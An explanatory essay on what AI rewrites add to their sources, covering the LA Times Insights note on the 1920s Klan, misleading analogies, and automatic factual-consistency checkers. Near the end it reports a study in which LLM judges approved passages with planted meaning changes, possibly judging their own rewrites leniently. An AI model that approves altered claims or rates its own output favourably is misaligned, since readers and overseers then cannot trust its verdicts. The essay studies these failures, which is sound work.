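On 3 March 2025, *Los Angeles Times* owner Patrick Soon-Shiong introduced Insights, an AI feature that added notes to opinion pieces. One was a column by Gustavo Arellano about Anaheim, which had removed four Ku Klux Klan members from its city council a century earlier. The current council had not acknowledged the anniversary. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on Anaheim's history and argued that the city's leaders should reflect on how to fight white supremacy, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner’s AI Bot Defends KKK*.

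Insights added a note saying that some local historical accounts present the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". The note appeared under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", according to the technology site The Decoder. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that the newspaper removed the feature from the column a day after the launch.

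The note added a claim about how other people have written about the Klan. It didn't misstate anything in Arellano's column, and the added claim may well be accurate, but a reader can't easily check it because the note doesn't identify any of the accounts. The note's last four words are also ambiguous, since they can mean either that the accounts wrongly play down a real threat, which fits Arellano's argument, or that the threat was smaller than he suggests.

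The heading makes readers more likely to take the second meaning. A sentence criticising people for minimising the Klan would agree with Arellano, so readers who see this one under "Different Views" will probably take it as a defence of the Klan. The heading was presumably a fixed part of the feature. If so, the model may have written a defensible sentence that became misleading when it appeared under that heading.

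News coverage of the incident also added framing. The Daily Beast wrote in its headline that the bot "defends" the Klan. In a follow-up on 7 March, Arellano pointed out that reports had repeated only part of the note, and he italicized "minimizing its ideological threat". TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, which describes the follow-up, also quotes a complaint that journalists should have been precise about what the tool had written. When a report omits the four words Arellano italicized, its readers can't see that the note could be read as agreeing with him.

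The addition is disputed and was misleading in context, but nobody appears to have shown that it was false. This is a much less clear-cut failure than Grok's, although the public reaction was fierce.

### Why framing is hard to correct

A text can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the full report of the blood-pressure trial records that two participants died, one in each group, and a rewrite contains these two sentences:

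> The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo. Two participants died during the trial.

Both statements are correct, and a fact-checker who compared them with the report would pass them. But many readers will conclude that the drug may have killed two people. An editor would need to add that one of the two was taking the placebo, and only someone who has read the report will know that this is missing.

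An editor can replace a wrong number with the right one from the source, but the source often has no replacement for framing the model added. To refute the claim that lawmakers wanted to ban TikTok in return for Chinese policy, an editor would have to read the lawmakers' statements about the ban and find no sign of that motive. No evidence could refute the claim that 1989 was a pivotal year for regional statistics, so an editor can delete it or ask who holds that view, but can't correct it.

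According to Hagar and colleagues, readers catch a wrong name or date more easily than an unsupported interpretation, because the interpretation seems believable and fits the story they expect. They didn't test this on readers, but it fits their examples. Few readers would be surprised to read that a court filing is for lawyers, for instance, and people seldom check what doesn't surprise them. Hagar and colleagues therefore advise journalists to check whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic, and who made each claim.

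Asking a model to remove the framing can make it worse. Wikipedia's guide describes rewrites that introduced a promotional tone even though their edit summaries described them as removing one. The guide also warns editors against only deleting the phrases typical of AI writing, because they are often signs of deeper problems. If a sentence misdescribes its source, deleting "pivotal" leaves the error in place and makes it harder to notice.

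### When context is a service

Readers often need context to understand a fact. A patient who learns that a drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg doesn't know whether that is a lot, and a good explanation would address that. The passage about the Catalan institute, besides using the phrase "pivotal moment", placed the institute within a broader movement in Spain to decentralise government. This background is sound, because Spain did hand many powers to its regions after the constitution of 1978, and a foreign student might need it to understand why Catalonia has a statistical office.

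There is also no neutral version to compare a rewrite with. A summary of the trial that opens with the 4 mmHg emphasises the benefit, while one that opens with the 12 weeks emphasises how little anyone knows about long-term use, and both are accurate. Studies with a single annotator therefore call for caution, since one person may mark as unsupported interpretation what another considers a fair description.

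The defence works for emphasis, but not for everything presented as context. Where a photograph comes from, whom a document addresses, why lawmakers acted and who expressed an opinion are questions of fact, even when the answers are hard to find. Judgements of importance often include factual claims too. Calling a trial a "landmark" suggests that it changed medical practice or was unusually large, and both can be checked.

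A model can explain why something matters with claims that readers can check. "The largest trial of this drug so far" is more useful than "landmark", if it is true. Insights could have cited a specific local history as one that played down the Klan's racism. That would have been real context for Arellano's column, and readers could have looked up the book.

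## Analogies and comparisons

An explanation can also compare its subject with something the reader already knows. For example, a model asked to explain a textbook passage about an electric circuit might add that current flows through a wire like water through a pipe. This addition is hard to label true or false. People who use the analogy know that electricity isn't water, and a fact-checker who rejected it because of that difference would have to reject every analogy.

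### What an analogy claims

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an influential account of what such a sentence asserts. According to Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, an analogy states that relations found in a familiar system, the base, also hold in a less familiar one, the target. Her main example compares the atom with the solar system. Someone who hears it does roughly the following:

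1. They pair the objects: the nucleus with the sun, and the electrons with the planets.
2. They drop facts about single objects. The sun is yellow, but the nucleus needn't be.
3. They carry over relations between objects. Planets revolve around the sun, so electrons revolve around the nucleus.
4. They favour relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only "more massive" carries over, because mass helps explain the orbits and temperature doesn't.

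The fourth step lets a learner transfer a whole causal mechanism, including parts missing from the explanation. It depends only on how the facts about the base are connected, so it can produce false inferences as easily as true ones. Gentner treats the plausibility of the inferences as a separate matter. A physicist will know, for example, that electrons don't orbit the nucleus like planets, but a beginner may not.

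### Water in a pipe

The following example is invented, but it uses a standard analogy. BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?* compares the battery to a water pump and voltage to water pressure. Current then corresponds to the rate of flow, and a wire to a pipe.

| Inference | Water | Electricity | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pressure, more flow | A stronger pump moves more water | A higher voltage drives more current | Yes |
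| A narrower path reduces flow | A thin pipe carries less water | A thin wire carries less current | Yes |
| The loop uses nothing up | As much water returns to the pump as left it | As much current returns to the battery as left it | Yes |
| Doubling the pressure doubles the flow | Often false, because turbulence slows fast water | True of an ordinary resistor | Only for slow, smooth water flow |
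| A cut causes a spill | Water runs out of the cut pipe | Current stops, because air barely conducts | No |

Gentner uses a similar inference to show how the fourth step works. In the analogy "heat is like water", applied to a warm house in winter, people carry over the knowledge that a punctured vessel leaks, because it links a cause to an effect, but not the knowledge that a vessel has a lid. The inference about leaking is correct for heat, which escapes through a hole in the roof, but wrong for electric current, and a reader can't tell this from the water analogy alone. Someone who sees nothing coming out of a cut mains cable may conclude that it is safe, although touching the live end can send current through the body.

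The writer may have meant only the part of the water analogy about pressure and flow, but the reader doesn't know that. Still, every analogy fails somewhere, so one bad inference isn't enough to make it false. A fairer test is whether the analogy explains its intended point correctly and whether its readers are likely to draw false inferences from it. By this test, the water analogy is good for a pupil learning why a higher voltage makes a bulb brighter and bad for someone about to repair a lamp, while a definition of voltage would be equally true for both.

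### Misconceptions from a single analogy

*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes misconceptions found in open-ended discussions with medical students. Several came from comparing blood vessels with household plumbing. In plumbing, resistance is the main opposition to flow, and it depends mostly on the width of the pipe. Blood vessels stretch and the heart pushes blood in pulses, so blood flow also meets kinds of opposition that don't occur in rigid pipes with steady pressure. Students either ignored these or treated them as resistance. They thought, for instance, that a vessel's stretchiness mattered only because stretching changes its width.

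The students knew that blood vessels are flexible, but they kept conclusions that are true only of rigid pipes. Most had also received a full account of what opposes blood flow. Spiro and colleagues report that such misconceptions arose even when teachers and textbooks stressed an analogy's limits. If so, a chatbot's warning that "this is only an analogy" may not help much.

A single word can have the same effect. Between heartbeats, the stretched arteries recoil and push blood along, but teachers sometimes call this period "run-off", which suggests that the blood drains away passively. A model that replaces technical terms with everyday ones could introduce a similarly misleading comparison without writing an explicit analogy.

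Spiro and colleagues' remedy is to add further analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in the earlier ones. They illustrate it with muscle fibres, which contract when tiny arms pull on neighbouring filaments:

- A rowing crew gives a good picture of the arms, but wrongly suggests that they all pull in time and can get tangled.
- Two crews facing each other and rowing towards the middle correct the direction of the pull.
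- A turnbuckle, a threaded device that draws two rods together, adds the idea that the arms pull on something attached, and that the fibre can shorten only so far.
- Chinese finger cuffs, the woven tubes that tighten when pulled, show that there is also a limit to how far the fibre can stretch.
- A ship where someone calls out which rowers should pull shows that only some of the arms work at any moment.

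The student then combines these into one mental picture, keeping only the sound part of each.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Spiro and colleagues don't report how many students had each misconception, and they had not finished any formal test of the remedy. Students had also made up some of the bad analogies themselves, such as comparing a failing heart to an overstretched balloon. This reverses cause and effect, since the heart enlarges because it is failing. The argument also concerns advanced learners, and Spiro and colleagues accept that a single analogy helps beginners. A patient who wants to know why narrowed arteries are bad probably loses little by thinking of pipes. A reader who needs more can easily ask a chatbot for a second analogy that is accurate where the first is misleading, though it may add errors of its own.

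### Analogies written by language models

There is little direct evidence on how often models' analogies mislead. The most useful count, in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), covers only 30 analogies. GPT-4o wrote three for each of ten physics and biology concepts in Chinese high-school textbooks. Three of the researchers checked the analogies for errors and judged 16 of the 30 correct.

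| Error | Share of the 30 analogies |
|---|---|
| The objects defy physical laws or common sense | 27% |
| The analogy doesn't match the concept and leads to misconceptions | 23% |
| The same object plays different roles | 23% |
| The text contradicts itself | 3% |

Some analogies had more than one error. Only the second row directly concerns false inferences about the concept, so the share of analogies that could lead readers to such inferences may be closer to a quarter than to a half. Shao and colleagues then added four rules to the prompt, such as not forcing similarities that don't exist, but the number of correct analogies stayed at 16. They also had GPT-4o pick the best of its three candidates for each concept. All five of its choices in biology were correct, but three of the five in physics were wrong. Newer models may do better.

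The researchers also tested whether the analogies helped 49 students aged 15 to 17. All the students received textbook explanations of four unfamiliar concepts, and half also got GPT-4o's analogies. Both biology analogies were correct, but the researchers deliberately used a faulty one for one of the two physics concepts, nuclear fission and fusion. The students then answered 20 multiple-choice questions, and 44 of them gave answers complete enough to use. Those with analogies did better in biology, by a margin that chance alone would produce only about 4% of the time, but there was no clear difference in physics.

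The analogies also appear to have hurt biology students on one question, about the immune response. The share of correct answers was 27 percentage points lower among students with analogies, although on three other questions it was more than 25 points higher. Some students believed that plasma cells recognise antigens, the foreign substances that trigger an immune response. According to the textbook, other cells, such as B cells, recognise antigens, and plasma cells release antibodies. The analogy covered the antibodies but not antigen recognition. Two of the students interviewed had read the analogy first and gone back to the textbook only if the answer still seemed unclear. With 22 students in each group, a gap on one question could be due to chance, but this one fits Spiro and colleagues' point that learners tend to reduce a concept to whatever the analogy covers.

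Students given analogies were also more confident in both subjects, though they did no better in physics. Confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. Shao and colleagues conclude that such analogies aren't yet suitable for students working alone. That is reasonable for GPT-4o, though the test was small and took place in one school.

Analogies were more useful to teachers. In a one-week field study, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught one class with GPT-4o's analogies and another without. They used only six of the 13 analogies on offer and altered three of those. The biology teacher rejected a comparison of catalysis, the speeding up of reactions, to a "high-speed elevator" because elevators carry things, and students could have confused catalysis with transport, another job that proteins do. The water analogy needs the same kind of check for wrong inferences that the particular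 students might draw. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the teacher knew which class was which and only two classes took part.

Expert ratings in computing look much better. In *ANVIL*, Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026) asked 11 university teachers to rate GPT-4o's analogies for nine topics. On a four-point scale, the median rating for how well the parts corresponded was 3 or 4 for most topics. GPT-5.2 then graded 50 analogies and gave 92% of them at least a 3.

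Those 92% may still include misleading analogies, because the grade is an average over the parts of the concept. Suppose the judge grades three of an analogy's four correspondences 4 ("robust") and the other 1 ("misleading"). The average is 3.25, which rounds to 3, so the analogy passes. The judge also looks for a counterpart to each property in the concept's definition. A definition of electric current is unlikely to mention cut wires, so the judge could give the water analogy full marks without considering the spill.

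An automated judge is probably more useful for ranking analogies than for scoring them. In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) had seven graduate students score and rank 45 analogies, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students' rankings more reliably than with their exact scores. They also tested 12 models and found that listing the matching parts first, such as nucleus and sun, substantially improved the explanations. They measured quality by similarity to human-written explanations, so familiar wording raises the score as well as sound reasoning.

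*Steering AI-Driven Personalization of Scientific Text for General Audiences* (Kim, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents TranSlider, a tool that generates personalised versions of scientific text. Chan and colleagues describe this as a study of personalisation by analogy that focused mainly on users' comments, preferences and behaviour. Such data can show whether readers enjoy an analogy drawn from their own lives, but they may enjoy it just as much when it has led them to a false conclusion.

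### Numerical comparisons

A comparison such as "about as risky as a long drive" can be easier to check because it claims that two quantities are similar. In an invented example, an accurate leaflet puts the risk of dying from a procedure at 1 in 100,000, and a model adds that this is "about as risky as driving 100 miles". That comparison can be checked against the actual death rate on American roads, which has recently been roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven.

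Risk per mile: 1.2 / 100,000,000 = 0.000000012

Risk of 100 miles: 100 × 0.000000012 = 0.0000012, or about 1 in 830,000

Distance that matches the procedure: 0.00001 / 0.000000012 ≈ 830 miles

The comparison therefore understates the risk of the procedure by a factor of about eight. The road figure is also rough for this purpose, because it includes pedestrians and other people outside the car. Leaving them out would lower the risk per mile and lengthen the matching drive, so the comparison would be even further off.

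A numerical comparison can be checked only if it is specific enough. "About as likely as being struck by lightning" could refer to the risk in a single year, which is around 1 in 1.2 million in the United States, or over an 80-year lifetime, which is around 1 in 15,000. A model could use the phrase for either risk and seem right. Anyone checking it first needs to know the period and whether the comparison is about deaths or injuries.

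Shao and colleagues mention that researchers have evaluated comparisons that make data easier to grasp by asking people how helpful they are and by measuring errors in people's estimates. Measuring errors is the better test of accuracy, since a reader could find the 100-mile drive very helpful and still underestimate the risk eightfold. Even a comparison with the right number can mislead. A patient told that an operation is as risky as an 830-mile drive may imagine a danger they could reduce by being careful, as a driver can, but they can do nothing under anaesthetic.

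## Checking a rewrite without a model answer

Researchers have traditionally tested summaries and translations by measuring how similar each one is to a reference, which is a version written by a person. Most rewrites have no reference. For example, a patient pastes an abstract into a chatbot because nobody has written a plain version, and if the patient paid a doctor to write one, they could read that instead.

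Even when a reference exists, it is a poor guide for judging additions. An editor explaining a news story that mentioned a call centre wrote "Workers at call centers help people over the phone." Another writer might have said that companies use call centres to handle complaints, which is just as good but shares few words with the editor's sentence. Alshatti and colleagues tried three reference-based measures on model-written explanations. The measures barely separated the sentences that made sense from those that didn't, scoring 0.52 to 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. Large LLM judges without a reference agreed with the human majority on 70–86% of sentences, though several small ones did no better than guessing.

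Those judgements were about whether a sentence made sense in its place, not whether it was true. One passage said that big cats split into several species about 6 million years ago, and a model added that this period was known as the Mesozoic Era, which in fact ended about 66 million years ago. The human annotators rated this false addition highly informative, while all the GPT judges rejected it. Alshatti and colleagues present the rejection as a mistake, but the judges were right to reject the addition, whatever their reasons.

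Reference-free checks compare a rewrite with its source or with outside evidence. The invented blood-pressure sentence can show how they work:

> In a 12-week trial of 212 adults, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo.

Suppose two rewrites both begin "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo." One then defines systolic pressure correctly, and the other mistakenly gives the definition of diastolic pressure.

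### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two passages and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Most training data for these models consists of single sentences, and the models can fail on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example in which a model put the probability that a document supported a summary at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. Their method compares sentences instead:

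1. Split the source and the rewrite into sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair of a source sentence and a rewrite sentence, and record the probability of support.
3. For each rewrite sentence, keep the highest probability, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these values over the whole rewrite.

In one example, the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, and it would be 0.985 without the last sentence.

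The blood-pressure source has only one sentence, so the third step has nothing to choose between. The restating sentence might score 0.97 and the correct definition 0.03, for an average of 0.50. The source doesn't define systolic pressure, so the wrong definition would also score about 0.03, and both rewrites would get the same score.

According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, finds the chunk that best supports each sentence of the rewrite and averages the results. Chunks this long help when the evidence for one sentence is spread over several neighbouring sentences in the source.

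*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model trained to combine evidence from several sentences. To make training examples, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a claim only when read together. For the claim that the drug in the blood-pressure trial lowered pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo, the pair might be "Pressure fell by 9 mmHg in the drug group" and "Pressure fell by 5 mmHg in the placebo group." GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another with one of them missing, which no longer supported the claim.

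On a benchmark that combines ten datasets, the best version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck cost about 400 times less to run than GPT-4. All three made many mistakes, though newer LLM judges may well be more accurate.

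MiniCheck has only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", and the second includes contradictions. It therefore gives "12 mmHg", which must be wrong if the source is accurate, the same label as a correct added definition, which the reader may have asked for. A model with three labels can separate the contradiction from the added definition, but it cannot tell whether the definition is correct.

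### Questions and answers

Another method relies on the idea that a rewrite and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built an early version, and Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared many ways of carrying out each step. If a rewrite claimed that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 12 mmHg more than placebo, their method would work roughly as follows:

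1. A program picks a phrase from the rewrite, such as "12 mmHg", as the expected answer.
2. A model writes a question to fit it: "By how much more than placebo did the drug lower systolic pressure?"
3. Another model tests whether the rewrite itself answers the question. If not, the program discards the question, because a badly worded question could lower the score of a sound rewrite.
4. The same model looks for the answer in the source and finds "4 mmHg".
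5. A further model scores how well the two answers match. The final score is the average over all the questions.

A mismatch between the rewrite's answer and the source's answer shows an editor which words to check, whereas an entailment score gives no reason. But if a rewrite adds a definition of systolic pressure, it leads to a question such as "What is systolic pressure?", which the source can't answer. QAFactEval scores unanswerable questions as 0, so the definition gets 0 whether it is right or wrong.

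The method may also miss changes in certainty, because it builds its questions around names and noun phrases. Changing "may lower blood pressure" to "lowers blood pressure" leaves these unchanged.

### Single claims and an LLM judge

A source may support only part of a sentence, such as the trial's length in "The trial lasted 12 weeks and showed that the drug is safe." Some checks therefore split each sentence into single claims and have an LLM grade each one, as Chan and colleagues did with plain-language summaries.

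Checking a text claim by claim takes many comparisons. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 claims each, so checking every claim against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

Splitting sentences into parts before checking them didn't clearly make the verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4 points, and multiplied the cost by two to four. It still helps show which part of a sentence is wrong.

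Splitting a rewrite into separate claims can also remove the link between them that needs checking. "The drug lowered systolic pressure, so it prevents strokes" would probably become two claims, that the drug lowered systolic pressure and that it prevents strokes. The split would drop the misleading "so", and a judge relying on general medical knowledge might accept both claims.

### Unmatched words in a translation

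Nearly every word in a translation should correspond to something in the source, so the check for added words can be more mechanical. Vasileva and Sim used a program called CheckAlign for this. An alignment program first pairs words in the translation with matching words in the source. CheckAlign then flags any run of *n* or more consecutive words in the translation that have no partner. Vasileva and Sim found that *n* had to be two or three to catch small additions.

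An Italian translation of the blood-pressure sentence might turn "the drug" into "il farmaco, ben tollerato" ("the drug, well tolerated"). The last two words have no counterpart in the English sentence, so CheckAlign would flag them if *n* is two but not if it is three. It would not flag "il nuovo farmaco" ("the new drug") at either setting, because only one word is added.

Setting *n* to one would catch it but cause many more false alarms. Even with *n* set to two, CheckAlign might flag part of a correct phrase, such as the Italian "in più rispetto al" ("more than"), if the aligner matched only two of its four words.

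With that setting, CheckAlign caught 17 of the 22 faulty additions in the English–Italian sample described earlier. The five it missed were all single words. It also raised 59 false alarms, so only 22% of its alarms were right. A version of the company's quality checker with extra training on added text raised no false alarms but caught only four of the 22 additions.

CheckAlign did much better with larger additions. On a set of 44 French and Dutch translations, half of which contained large chunks of added text, 95% of its alarms were correct and it caught 95% of the additions. But it can't determine whether the added words are true, and it would be little use for checking an explanation written for a patient, where almost every helpful sentence contains words with no counterpart in the source.

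### Support and truth

When the source is the only evidence, all four methods treat a true addition much like a false one. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this in *SummaC*, calling a summary with correct background from elsewhere "accurate but inconsistent". They chose to flag all such additions because the summarisers of the time were mostly wrong when they added something. This shortcut is reasonable for summaries but not for explanations.

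Checking a rewrite against general knowledge can miss false statements about the source. Suppose a rewrite claims that "the trial showed that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke", but the trial didn't show this. A check against medical textbooks may still pass the sentence, because high blood pressure does raise the risk of stroke.

| Sentence in the rewrite | Does the source support it? | Do textbooks support it? | What an editor should do |
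|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug beat placebo by 4 mmHg." | Yes | No, they don't cover this trial | Keep it |
| The correct definition of systolic pressure | No | Yes | Keep it if the reader wants an explanation |
| The wrong definition | No | No | Correct or delete it |
| "The trial showed that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke." | No | Yes, except for the credit to the trial | Remove the credit |

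A rewrite therefore needs both checks, and the checker also has to know what each sentence is supposed to do. The correct definition and the sentence about strokes can get the same pair of results, although only the definition is sound. A sentence about what the trial found needs support from the source, while a sentence that explains a term needs to be true.

### Sorting the sentences first

PlainQAFact, the checking program that You and Guo built alongside their PlainFact dataset, sorts sentences in this way:

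1. A classifier trained on PlainFact's human labels marks each sentence as restating the abstract or explaining something.
2. For explaining sentences only, a search program retrieves passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a reference work for doctors. These passages join the abstract as evidence.
3. The program asks and answers questions much as QAFactEval does, and gives each sentence a score.
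4. It averages the scores, weighting each kind of sentence by how many there are.

If *s* is the average score of the restating sentences, *e* the average score of the explaining ones, and *n*ₛ and *n*ₑ their numbers, then

score = (*s* × *n*ₛ + *e* × *n*ₑ) / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₑ)

Consider a summary with six restating sentences that average 0.9 and four explaining ones that average 0.6:

(0.9 × 6 + 0.6 × 4) / 10 = 0.78

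The respectable total obscures the four weaker explanations, which could even be three that score 0.8 and one that scores 0. Adding ten more restating sentences at 0.9 would raise the total to 0.84 without improving any explanation. Reporting the two averages separately would be more useful, and it would be easy because the program has to calculate both anyway.

The table shows how well the score separated true summaries from false ones when You and Guo tested it. Each result is the percent chance that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50.

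| Test | PlainQAFact | QAFactEval | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlainFact, all sentences | 96.4 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| PlainFact, explanations only | 83.3 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| FareBio, summaries written by LLMs | 66.1 | 81.6 | 75.7 |

Explanations were harder to check than whole summaries for all three methods. Outside evidence helped PlainQAFact, which scored 72.7 on the sentences its classifier had marked as explanations when it had only the abstract, and 81.0 when it also had the textbooks and StatPearls. Its lead over QAFactEval on explanations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

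The PlainFact results may be too optimistic because GPT-4o produced the false summaries by altering correct human sentences. Such errors may be easier to detect than those models make when writing their own summaries. GPT-4o also judged its own alterations, which may have helped it.

On FareBio, which contains natural errors, six of the seven other methods did better than PlainQAFact. You and Guo blame the dataset. Its annotators labelled any sentence they could trace to the source as factual, even if it contained a mistake, and only 33 of the 207 summaries in the test counted as false. PlainQAFact's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 82. These objections are fair, but there is still no good evidence that PlainQAFact catches the errors models actually make.

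The paper by You and Guo also describes how the program goes wrong. In one case the expected answer was "pregnancy", but the evidence didn't contain the right term, and the program answered "cycle control". In other cases, the search returned irrelevant passages or the program wrote a question that the evidence couldn't answer. Failures like these can lower the score of a true sentence.

### Agreement with experts on single summaries

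A check may rank systems correctly and still be unreliable for any one text. Joseph and colleagues compared automatic scores with the two medical students' ratings of how accurately each summary reported the trial. On average, the students rated Alpaca's summaries highest, then GPT-4's, then Llama-2's. QAFactEval, AlignScore and QuestEval, another question-answering method, ranked the three models in the same order.

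They did much worse on individual summaries. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the summaries matched the students', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Match with the students' ranking |
|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.41 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 |
| AlignScore | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, after first extracting the key facts of the trial | 0.63 |

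Even 0.41 may overstate how well QAFactEval agrees with the students. The ranking includes summaries from all three models, and Alpaca mostly copied from the abstracts. QAFactEval gave Alpaca an average of 3.68 out of 5 and GPT-4 only 1.98, while the students gave them 3.53 and 3.33 out of 4. Copying rather than rephrasing seems to have raised QAFactEval's scores far more than the students', so part of the agreement may come simply from detecting copied text.

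Joseph and colleagues didn't test the metrics on the additions, because that would have required outside sources. In a later pilot study on the same summaries, You and Guo found that existing metrics were insensitive to whether added information was correct. Such scores might still help a developer comparing two systems, but they would be of very little use to a patient with one summary.

### Harmless rewording, harmful changes

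A reliable check should give the same result when only the wording changes. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested whether six reference-free metrics do this. They used summaries of science fiction stories and human rights judgments, and answers based on computer science papers. They had GPT-4o change each text in seven ways meant to preserve its accuracy, including replacing words with synonyms, shortening the text and inserting a sentence from the source.

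None of the six metrics was fully stable. AlignScore and the simple version of SummaC described above were the least reliable. MiniCheck and a metric called UniEval were steadier, but both still had trouble with negations that keep the meaning, such as changing "the drug worked" to "the drug did not fail to work".

The scores also depended on the metric and its settings. When Mujahid and colleagues compared each sentence of a legal summary with single sentences from the judgment, the average AlignScore was 0.36. When they included two neighbouring sentences on each side, the average rose to 0.64, although the summaries were the same. UniEval scored those summaries between 0.81 and 0.84. A score of 0.64 therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric and settings produced it.

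The study has no human ratings of accuracy, so it can't show which metrics are right, only which stay steady when a text is edited. A program that gave every text 0.5 would be perfectly steady. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to check that GPT-4o's edits preserved the meaning, but they acknowledge that some may have changed it. In those cases, a lower score would have been correct.

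Kaliutau tested the reverse in November 2026, asking whether LLM judges notice a change that does matter. The test used 80 short passages with one planted change in each, such as "some" to "all", "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four judges saw each altered passage in three conditions:

- **Edit alone:** the rest of the passage stayed the same.
- **Reworded:** Gemma 4 31B rewrote everything around the altered sentence, which stayed word for word the same.
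- **Reworded, with checklist:** the judges saw the same rewrites, but their instructions now told them to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject any change in certainty.

Every altered passage should have failed. The table shows how many the judges approved, out of the usable answers.

| Judge | Edit alone | Reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
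|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable answer in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist then lowered them by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No passage moved in the opposite direction in either comparison.

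The judges sometimes noticed the change. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". It approved the reworded version, noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that it considered unimportant to the overall meaning. Under the original instructions, the judges had to decide only whether the meaning was preserved, so the checklist probably worked partly by making clear how strict they should be.

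Gemma was the most lenient judge. It had also written the rewrites, so it may have rated its own prose more leniently. That can't fully explain the leniency, because Gemma also approved 34 of the passages in which nothing had been reworded.

This is a small study by a single author. All the errors were planted, one annotator selected them, and one model did all the rewriting. Kaliutau set standards in advance for complete data and sound control results, but only three of the eight comparisons met them. Even so, the missing answers couldn't have reversed any of the effects.

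A review of 24 of the rewrites found that 20 contained another change that may have shifted the meaning, so the judges may have rejected some for reasons unrelated to the planted edit. The test also included no thorough rewrites that preserved the meaning, so it doesn't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject.

### Why most alarms can be false

How often a check wrongly flags sound sentences matters a great deal, because most sentences in a typical rewrite are sound. Suppose 5% of sentences contain a false addition, and a check catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the other sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences:

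- 50 contain a false addition, and the check flags 40 of them.
- 950 do not, and the check flags 95 of them.

That makes 135 flagged sentences, of which 40, or about 30%, are actually false. An editor who deleted all of them would remove more than two accurate sentences for each false one.

The check is still useful for deciding what to read first. An editor who read only the 135 flagged sentences would find 40 of the 50 false additions. The other ten would be among the 865 unflagged sentences, a rate of about 1.2%, compared with 5% across all the sentences.

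In general, if *p* is the share of sentences with a false addition, *c* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of other sentences that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | False additions (*p*) | Caught (*c*) | Wrongly flagged (*f*) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
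| Original example | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Catches every false addition | 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| Fewer false alarms | 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| More errors in the text | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% more than doubles the share of alarms that are correct, while catching every false addition barely raises it. The same check looks much better on a text with more errors, as the last row shows. A result from a test set full of mistakes therefore won't carry over to ordinary rewrites, where mistakes are rarer.

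A high detection score can be misleading when most of the test items contain errors. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* describes an entry in the 2025 SimpleText contest that detected spurious sentences by combining a text classifier, a similarity score, an entailment model and an LLM judge. It achieved an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are spurious with the share of spurious sentences caught. But the reported figures imply that roughly nine in ten test items were spurious, so a program that flagged everything would also score about 0.95.

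The classifier alone scored 0.95 without reading the source, while the LLM judge, which did read it, scored 0.84. Another measure, the chance that a spurious item gets a higher score than a sound one, doesn't depend on how common errors are. On that measure the judge did slightly better, scoring 0.68 to the classifier's 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5.

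## Whether training for helpfulness encourages additions

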